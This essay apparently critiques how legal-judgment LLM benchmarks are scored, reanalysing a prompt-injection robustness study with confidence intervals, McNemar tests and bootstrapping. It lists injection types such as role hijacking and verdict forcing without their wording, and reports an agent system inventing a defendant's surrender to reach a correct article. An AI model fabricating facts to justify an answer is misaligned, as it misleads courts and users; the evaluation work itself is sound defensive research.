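A charge is either right or wrong, but a set of articles can be partly right. If *G* is the gold set and *P* the predicted set, the standard scores are:

- *Exact match*: 1 if *P = G*, otherwise 0.
- *Precision*: *|P ∩ G| / |P|*, the share of predicted articles that are correct.
- *Recall*: *|P ∩ G| / |G|*, the share of correct articles that the model predicted.
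- *F1*: *2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)*, which combines precision and recall.

If nobody has committed an offence, both sets may be empty, in which case the last three formulas divide by zero. The usual remedy is to give the empty prediction full marks.

None of these scores looks at the edit itself. Suppose two men steal some phones. The defendant is a repeat offender and denies everything, and the gold set is {264, 25, 64, 65}, where Article 25 covers joint crimes. The edit has him surrender and confess, which adds Article 67 and makes five articles. Three models answer as follows:

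| Model | Base answer | Edited answer | Exact match after | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 264, 64, 65 | 264, 64, 65, 67 | No | 0.89 |
| B | 264, 25, 64, 65 | 264, 25, 64, 65 | No | 0.89 |
| C | 264, 25, 64, 65, 67 | 264, 25, 64, 65, 67 | Yes | 1.00 |

Only model A changed its answer when the surrender was added. It missed the joint crime both before and after the edit, so it scores zero on exact match, and its F1 is the same as that of model B, which did not change its answer. Model C gets full marks after the edit because it lists Article 67 whether or not the case includes a surrender.

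To fix this, a tester can score the articles that the edit should add or remove. Let *G′* and *P′* be the gold and predicted sets for the edited case. An article in *G′* but not in *G* counts as correct if the model predicts it only after the edit, and an article in *G* but not in *G′* counts as correct if the model predicts it only before. The *edit score* is the share of these articles that the model handles correctly. It is 1 for model A and 0 for the other two. A tester should count changes to any other article separately as side effects, because the edit score does not penalize a model that adds Article 67 correctly but drops Article 65 for no reason.

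The edit score should supplement exact match, since model A still gives the court an incomplete list. It should also keep general and specific provisions separate. Otherwise, if the correct set is {263, 25, 64, 65, 67} and a model predicts 264 instead of 263, it gets an F1 of 0.8 despite mistaking robbery (263) for theft (264).

Combining the scores for specific and general provisions also hides how differently models handle them. On the court records in LeCaRDv2, the legal model DISC-LawLLM had an F1 of 69.3 for specific provisions and 4.1 for general ones. It predicted so few general provisions that it found only 2% of them. DeepSeek v3 found 45% of the general provisions, but only 10% of those it listed were correct. Readers need precision and recall as well as F1 to see that DISC-LawLLM needs to list more general provisions and DeepSeek v3 far fewer.

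### Exact match and the injection results

The choice of score matters most in Chen and colleagues' injection test, where a case has to be right before the attack to count towards the attack success rate:

| System, all using GPT-5.2 | Attack success rate | Clean-correct retention | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 49.9% | 15.7% | 26.0% |
| Plain question | 56.3% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| With legal reasoning steps | 54.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
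| With worked examples | 53.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |

Dividing retention by the share of clean-correct cases that survived the attack gives accuracy before the attack. If both rates come from the same cases, this accuracy is about 31% for LexGuard and 2% for the plain question. Such low figures are plausible because these cases have four or five articles on average, and a single extra or missing article makes an answer wrong. However, the plain question's attack success rate would then be based on only 2% of the cases and would provide little information about the rest.

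LexGuard's results by type of attack have the same weakness. With format mimicking on LeCaRDv2, it got three of 36 cases right before the attack and all three wrong after it, so the attack success rate was 100%. One other case went from wrong to right. The eight rates in this breakdown are all 50% or higher, so they cannot average to the 49.9% in the main results. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

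Invariance isn't conclusive either. When asked the plain question, the model listed a different set of articles in 94% of the attacked cases, but long lists of general provisions may vary almost as much without an attack. Running the clean cases twice would show how much they vary. Defining a clean-correct case by the specific provision alone would also help, since an attacker who wants an acquittal cares about the offence and not about whether the model lists Article 64. The attack success rate would then be calculated over more cases.

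### Strategies that ignore the law

A quick way to judge a measure is to work out what a program with no legal knowledge would score on it. In the next table, the defendant in the base case is guilty, and a should-change edit makes him innocent. The random choice among four charges belongs to a separate task.

| Measure | Always "guilty" | Always "not guilty" | Coin toss | Random choice of four charges | Right at first, switches after any edit |
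|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should-change: raw change rate | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Should-change: pair accuracy | 0% | 0% | 25% | 6.25% | 100% |
| Should-change: correct-update rate | 0% | No cases | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Should-not-change: invariance | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Should-not-change: pair accuracy | 100% | 0% | 25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Injection: attack success rate | 0% | No cases | 50% | 75% | 100% |

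Choosing at random among four charges gives a raw change rate of 75%, higher than the 72% of the model in the weapon example. Invariance is no better as a measure, because a program that acquits everyone gets a perfect score. A program can also reach 100% pair accuracy on one kind of edit, but no program in the table gets more than 25% on both kinds.

A real model can behave almost like the program that always answers "not guilty". When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their method that protects justified convictions, GLM-4-9B corrected 99.81% of its wrongful convictions in the selected pairs but kept only 2.90% of the matching justified ones. It got both answers right in 2.70% of the pairs.

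### One figure or several

A developer choosing between 50 versions of a model needs some way to rank them, and a single combined score provides one. Readers will also compare systems by one number even if the tester doesn't supply it, so supplying a good one at least stops them from using invariance as that number.

Averaging accuracy over all the pairs is a poor way to summarize the results because the average depends on how many of each kind of edit the test contains. Suppose system A gets 50% of pairs right when the edit should change the answer and 90% when it should not, while system B gets 70% right in both cases. With equal numbers of each kind, both systems average 70%. If four-fifths of the edits should not change the answer, A's average rises to 82%, and if four-fifths should change it, A's average falls to 58%. B's average stays at 70% throughout.

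*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes another kind of combined score, which lowers a model's accuracy score if it answers altered versions of a question inconsistently. This works for should-not-change edits. For should-change edits, the tester would have to define consistency as answering every version correctly, or the score would penalise a model for correctly changing its answer.

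Wu and colleagues' combined figure is the best of these. It is the share of cases in which the model answers all three versions correctly (the original, the decisive edit and the irrelevant edit). A program that always gives the same answer scores zero, and a coin toss scores 12.5%. MiniMax-M3 with thinking scored 47.6%, GLM-5.3-Flash 42.8% and MiniMax-M3 without thinking 38.0%.

Even the combined figure doesn't show how stable a model is on the cases it can solve. MiniMax-M3 with thinking was quite stable on such cases. It failed the irrelevant edit in 59 of the 250 cases overall, but in only eight of the 127 cases where it got both the original and the decisive edit right. The combined figure also gives wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals the same weight, which few criminal lawyers would accept.

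I would use the combined figure to choose between versions during development and publish a small table of counts with it.

 This invented example includes the 100 should-change pairs from above:

| Second run | Pairs | Right first time | Right second time | Both right | Answer moved | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 100 | 80 | 79 | 77 | 6 | 0 |
| Should-change edit | 100 | 80 | 63 | 55 | 72 | 1 |
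| Should-not-change edit | 100 | 80 | 76 | 72 | 15 | 1 |
| Injection | 100 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 29 | 2 |

Readers can calculate every measure for pairs and attacks from these counts. The attack success rate, for example, is 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. The first row shows that three of the 80 correct answers would have become wrong just from asking again. For sets of articles, the table needs separate versions for general and specific provisions.

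### Scoring the reasons

A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. LexGuard's agents got Article 67 right in the methamphetamine case by inventing a surrender. Grading the reasoning would catch this, but Hu and colleagues note in their survey of legal evaluation that expert marking schemes are hard to apply to large datasets.

How often correct answers contain faulty reasoning depends heavily on how the errors are counted. Wu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, check 80 correct answers, and it found reasoning errors in 12 of them (15%). A human reviewer looked at 64 of the model's assessments, covering both right and wrong answers, and agreed with 57 of them on whether there was an error. The reviewer could see the assessments while judging the answers, which may have raised the agreement.

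A second experiment measured how many essential steps five models carried out correctly. A step was essential if it appeared in every valid derivation listed for the case. The models got 55% to 69% of the answers right but only 17.7% to 27.4% of the essential steps. The step scores probably make the reasoning look worse than it was, because models got no credit for steps they left unstated and many of the steps were routine logical operations. The 15% is probably closer to the share of correct answers with bad reasoning, although it comes from a small sample.

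Comparing the wording of a model's explanation with a reference explanation takes fewer resources but doesn't work well. On BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, all five models scored between 75.5% and 76.1%, even though they differed noticeably in how many valid steps they followed.

On hard questions, sound reasoning may support more than one answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of responses in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions about the same case. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The conclusions differed because the responses gave the arguments different weight.

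Reasons are more useful for explaining a failure. Wang and Song gave models sets of hateful sentences that differed only in the group they targeted. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed the sentence about women in 30 sets. In 22 of these, it described the sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a group, yet it recognised an attack on a protected group when the same sentence was about another group. Wang and Song treat these explanations as the standards the model states, which may not be what caused its answers.

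Paired cases make explanations easier to mark because the test builder already knows which fact matters. For the handbag case, a lawyer can check whether the explanation mentions the knife and applies the rule on weapons. For a should-not-change edit, the lawyer can check whether the explanation relies on the irrelevant fact. A lawyer could mark a few hundred explanations this way, and the results should go in a separate column so that a fluent explanation can't make up for a wrong charge. Every system should have to explain its answers in the same format, since asking for legal reasoning can change the verdict, as it did in Jeong and Lee's comparison of prompts.

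## Counting the uncertainty in the results

In Chen and colleagues' injection test, LexGuard lost 49.9% of the cases it had got right without an injection, and GPT-5.2 with the plain question lost 56.3%. To judge whether that gap could be due to chance, a reader needs to know how many cases are behind each figure. Chen and colleagues don't give those numbers, but a reader can often work them out, because a share of a small group can take only a few values. With 16 cases, for example, a rate can be 50%, 56.25% or 62.5%, but nothing in between. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses constraints of this kind to check whether a classifier's published scores could have come from the experiment described.

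### The headline rates

The paper reports an attack success rate of 0.5625 for the plain question, which is exactly 9/16. The rates for the other two prompts match 13/24 and 15/28. LexGuard's rate of 0.4988 requires a group of at least 401, because a fraction with a smaller denominator can't be that close to one half without equalling it.

| System, all using GPT-5.2 | Attack success rate | Smallest count that fits | Exact 95% interval | Retention | Implied accuracy before the attack |
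|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 0.4988 | 200 of 401 | 45–55% | 0.1571 | 31.3% |
| Plain question | 0.5625 | 9 of 16 | 30–80% | 0.0082 | 1.9% |
| With legal reasoning steps | 0.5417 | 13 of 24 | 33–74% | 0.0100 | 2.2% |
| With worked examples | 0.5357 | 15 of 28 | 34–72% | 0.0238 | 5.1% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. If the smallest counts are right, the interval for the plain question's rate runs from 30% to 80%, which includes all four published rates. The results therefore give no good reason to think that LexGuard resists injections better or worse than the plain question does.

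The counts are inferred, and multiples such as 18 of 32 also fit. They also depend on each rate being a single fraction, which may not be true. If seven of the plain question's cases survived, and they make up 0.82% of the total, it was tested on about 850 pairs. The same calculation gives about 1,100 pairs for the reasoning prompt, 546 for the worked examples and 1,280 for LexGuard. Either the systems were tested on different sets of cases, as seems to have happened in the cluster test, or Chen and colleagues averaged the rates of several groups.

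The last column divides retention by the share of initially correct answers that survived the attack. LexGuard's retention is 19 times that of the plain question. Its accuracy before the attack is about 17 times as high, while the share of correct answers that survive is only 1.15 times as high. Nearly all of the difference in retention therefore comes from LexGuard having more correct predictions before the attack, although Chen and colleagues take the retention figures as evidence that it better preserves them.

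### The results by type of attack

For LexGuard alone, the paper also breaks the results down by collection and type of injection. On LeCaRDv2, the fabricated-authority test has 38 pairs and an accuracy of 10.5% before the attack, which is four correct cases. An attack success rate of 50% therefore means that the attack succeeded in two of those four cases.

The second collection, LEEC, labels each defendant in a judgment separately. Its percentages don't fit the number of pairs listed. An accuracy of 7.7% on 32 pairs would mean about two and a half correct answers. All four percentages in that row fit a total of 39 instead. The other three rows fit totals of 37, 37 and 38, but the paper lists 30, 30 and 31 pairs. One possible explanation is that the listed numbers count judgments while the percentages are based on defendants, so that 32 judgments contain 39 defendants.

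| Collection | Injection | Cases | Right before | Of these, wrong after | Attack success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | Fabricated authority | 38 | 4 | 2 | 50.0% | 7–93% |
| | Format mimicking | 36 | 3 | 3 | 100.0% | 29–100% |
| | Role hijacking | 35 | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 19–99% |
| | Verdict forcing | 36 | 4 | 2 | 50.0% | 7–93% |
| LEEC | Fabricated authority | 39 | 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 9–99% |
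| | Format mimicking | 37 | 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 1–99% |
| | Role hijacking | 37 | 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 9–99% |
| | Verdict forcing | 38 | 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 9–99% |
| Total | | 296 | 26 | 17 | 65.4% | 44–83% |

Across both collections, each type of injection turned four or five of LexGuard's correct answers wrong. Format mimicking has the highest combined success rate, four out of five, only because LexGuard had five correct answers there and seven in each of the other types. The published success rate for format mimicking on LeCaRDv2 is twice that of verdict forcing, but these counts give little reason to call it the most dangerous attack.

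This breakdown differs from the headline results in more than the attack success rate. That rate averages about 66% here and 49.9% in the headline, but two separate runs could differ that much by chance, since the interval for 17 out of 26 includes 49.9%. Chance is a poor explanation for the other differences. Nine of the 296 cases were right both before and after the attack, a retention of 3.0% with an interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.7%, while the headline retention is 15.7%. The headline F1 is 0.559, but none of the eight rows here exceeds 0.350. The two tables probably describe different sets of cases or different ways of scoring.

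### Why so few cases count

GPT-5.2's results on ordinary LeCaRDv2 cases show how rarely it can get a whole list of articles right. It finds 81% of the correct specific provisions and 46% of the correct general ones. Consider a theft judgment with one specific provision and three general ones. If the model found each article independently, it would find all four only

*0.81 × 0.46³ ≈ 8%*

of the time. It must also add nothing else, and only 23% of the general provisions it lists are correct. An accuracy of about 2% before the attack is therefore believable.

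LexGuard finds about as many of the correct articles as GPT-5.2 but adds fewer wrong ones. This is more consistent with the 9% accuracy in the breakdown than with the 31% implied by the headline.

Low accuracy also makes the attack success rate hard to interpret, because some correct answers on clean cases are lucky. Suppose LexGuard has a 35% chance of producing the exact list for a certain case each time it runs. If it succeeds on the clean version, it still has a 65% chance of failing on a second run with no injection. The attack success rate in the recount is also 65%, so that rate alone can't show that the injections had any effect.

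### Intervals for small counts

The most common interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases is

*p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)*

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of interval. It relies on averages of many cases following a bell curve, so it fails on small groups. For the format-mimicking row, where LexGuard lost all three cases, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

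Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data for which they knew the true rates. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is

*(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

The Wilson interval is 15% to 85% for two cases out of four, and 44% to 100% for three out of three. The exact intervals in the tables are wider because they guarantee at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, and either choice is defensible. Miller and Bowyer disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because all three formulas give nearly the same answer for a test with thousands of independent cases. Legal tests seldom have that many when divided by offence or type of edit, so the Wilson interval is the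 better default.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Two separate intervals are a wasteful way to compare systems that answered the same questions. A hard case tends to defeat both systems, and that shared difficulty says nothing about which is better. Suppose systems A and B both answer 120 cases correctly before an injection, with these results afterwards:

| | B still right | B now wrong |
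|---|---|---|
| A still right | 52 | 20 |
| A now wrong | 8 | 40 |

A's attack success rate is 40% and B's is 50%. *McNemar's test* ignores the 92 cases where the systems did equally well or badly and looks only at the 28 where they differed. If neither system were better, those 28 should split about evenly. With *b* cases in favour of A and *c* in favour of B, the test calculates

*(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|20 − 8| − 1)² / 28 ≈ 4.3*

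A value this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the systems were equally robust. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would put that probability at about 12%, and many readers would dismiss the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the test to detect damage from compressing a model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, they estimate that ignoring the pairing can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

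The formula is an approximation that needs a reasonable number of disagreements. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25, treating each disagreement as the toss of a fair coin. Small tests can still be informative when nearly all the disagreements favour the same system. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method answers 20 questions, fixing eight errors and introducing one. If each disagreement were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

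The same test can compare one system's answers before and after an attack. In LexGuard's breakdown, 17 answers went from right to wrong, and the accuracy figures imply that three went from wrong to right. Rerunning a system without an attack should, on average, produce about as many gains as losses. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would then have a probability of about 0.3%, so the injections probably did harm. This is better evidence than the attack success rate, but it assumes that the 20 changes are independent, which is doubtful.

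McNemar's test also needs a shared set of cases. The headline attack success rates lack one because each covers only the cases that its own system got right before the attack, and more data would not change that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of mismatch to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Confidence intervals don't correct this, because they account only for chance in which cases the tester sampled.

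The simplest remedy is to compare attack success on the cases that both systems answered correctly before the attack. Those cases will be easier than average, so the tester should also compare the share of all cases that each system answers correctly both before and after the attack.

The number of attempts has to match too. If each of five wordings of an injection has an independent 20% chance of working on a case, the chance that at least one works is

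*1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%*

A system tested with five wordings and scored on the worst would look far weaker than an identical system tested with one.

### Resampling by base case

LexGuard's answer to a clean case can't depend on which injection comes later. In the breakdown, the number of clean-correct cases is almost constant across the four attack types (4, 3, 4 and 4 on LeCaRDv2, and 3, 2, 3 and 3 on LEEC). Chen and colleagues probably ran the same 40 or so cases from each collection through every type of attack, with a few answers missing. If so, the 26 clean-correct cases may be only seven different cases, each counted up to four times. A single lucky answer on a clean case could then produce four apparent attack successes.

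Edited facts raise the same difficulty. Suppose a test has eight edits for each of 100 base cases, and a model gets 60% of the 800 pairs right. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 3.4 percentage points either side. If all eight edits of a base case always succeeded or failed together, the test would effectively contain only 100 results, and the interval would be 9.6 points either side. The correct interval is somewhere between these two.

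Miller measured this effect on three ordinary benchmarks. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the usual one on a benchmark that repeats each mathematics question in several languages, much like rewording a legal case. It was 3.05 times the usual one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

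The usual solution is a *bootstrap* by base case. A program draws 100 cases at random from the 100 base cases, allowing repeats, and takes all eight edits of each. It calculates the score, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two systems, it draws the same base cases for both and records the difference in their scores each time.

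Each record in Chen and colleagues' set of 8,000 pairs identifies its base case and template, so anyone can resample the data by base case. A stricter analysis would resample whole templates, because cases built from one bribery story, for example, share most of their wording. For injections, it would also resample the injection wordings.

Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of having very few base cases, because Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small samples. For small tests with related questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the grouping explicitly gave accurate intervals. With seven base cases, it would be more useful to print all seven and let people read them.

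### Many categories at once

Chen and colleagues report LexGuard's results for seven categories of edit, eight combinations of collection and injection, and 11 statute clusters. If a tester checked each of these 26 groups for an unusual score, using the customary 5% threshold, and LexGuard actually performed equally well on all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

*1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74%*

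if the checks were independent. *Holm's correction* deals with this by comparing the smallest probability with 0.05/26, the next with 0.05/25, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, which suits a developer looking for weaknesses to investigate.

Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to a published ranking of nine models on about 14,000 exam questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. The individual answers weren't public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' results as independent. A paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps.

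Some groups are too small to test. The evalstats library, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items. LexGuard's eight injection rows each have at most four clean-correct cases, and its 11 clusters each have at most four evaluations. One option is to report only the combined result. Another is to use a *hierarchical model*, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends for data with this structure. It estimates all the groups together and moves the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Format mimicking, with three losses out of three, would therefore get an estimate well below 100%. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based mostly on data from the other attacks.

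### How many cases a comparison needs

A tester should decide in advance how large a difference matters. Suppose the aim is to tell an attack success rate of 50% from one of 40%. Miller's formula for the number of independent cases is

*n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² v / δ²*

where *δ* is the difference to detect and *v* is the variance of the difference between the systems' scores on a single case. The two *z* values are 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the systems' failures are unrelated, *v* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.49, so

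*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.1² ≈ 385*

Each system needs 385 clean-correct cases. With only 16 each, the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect would be about 49 points.

If the systems tend to fail on the same cases, fewer cases are enough. Systems A and B in the example disagreed on 23% of the cases. The variance is that share minus *δ²*, or about 0.22, and the formula gives 176 cases. The 120 cases in the example were therefore too few to be reliable, and a repeat of the experiment could easily miss the difference. Both totals, 176 and 385, refer to base cases. Running four injections on each of 100 base cases gives 400 pairs, but these may provide much less information than 385 independent pairs.

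A tester would need to collect many more than 385 cases, because only those the model answers correctly before any change count. At LexGuard's implied accuracy of 31%, getting 385 would take about 1,230 cases. With the plain question, which has an accuracy of 1.9%, it would take about 20,500. Changing the definition of a correct answer would save more work than any statistical method. If a case counted as correct whenever the charge was right, and the model got the charge right 80% of the time, 482 cases would be enough.

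Running each case several times also reduces uncertainty, up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and further repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds in total. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so only adding more questions can reduce it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers steadier, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

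### What to publish

Most of the uncertainty about LexGuard's injection results would disappear if readers had the individual answers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which also tests models on pairs, publishes the raw score of all 19 models on every pair, so anyone can recalculate its figures without running a model. A legal test should publish:

- one row for every answer, with the base case, template, edit or injection, exact wording, run number, gold label, full model output and extracted answer;
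- the numerator and denominator of every percentage, including the number of clean-correct cases and missing answers;
- the formula for each measure, and whether it averages over cases or over groups;
- the cases that each system answered, and the four counts for McNemar's test wherever two systems are compared;
- the method behind each interval, and whether it resamples pairs, base cases or templates;
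- the results of running the unedited cases a second time;
- the number of comparisons the tester made, including those left out of the paper.
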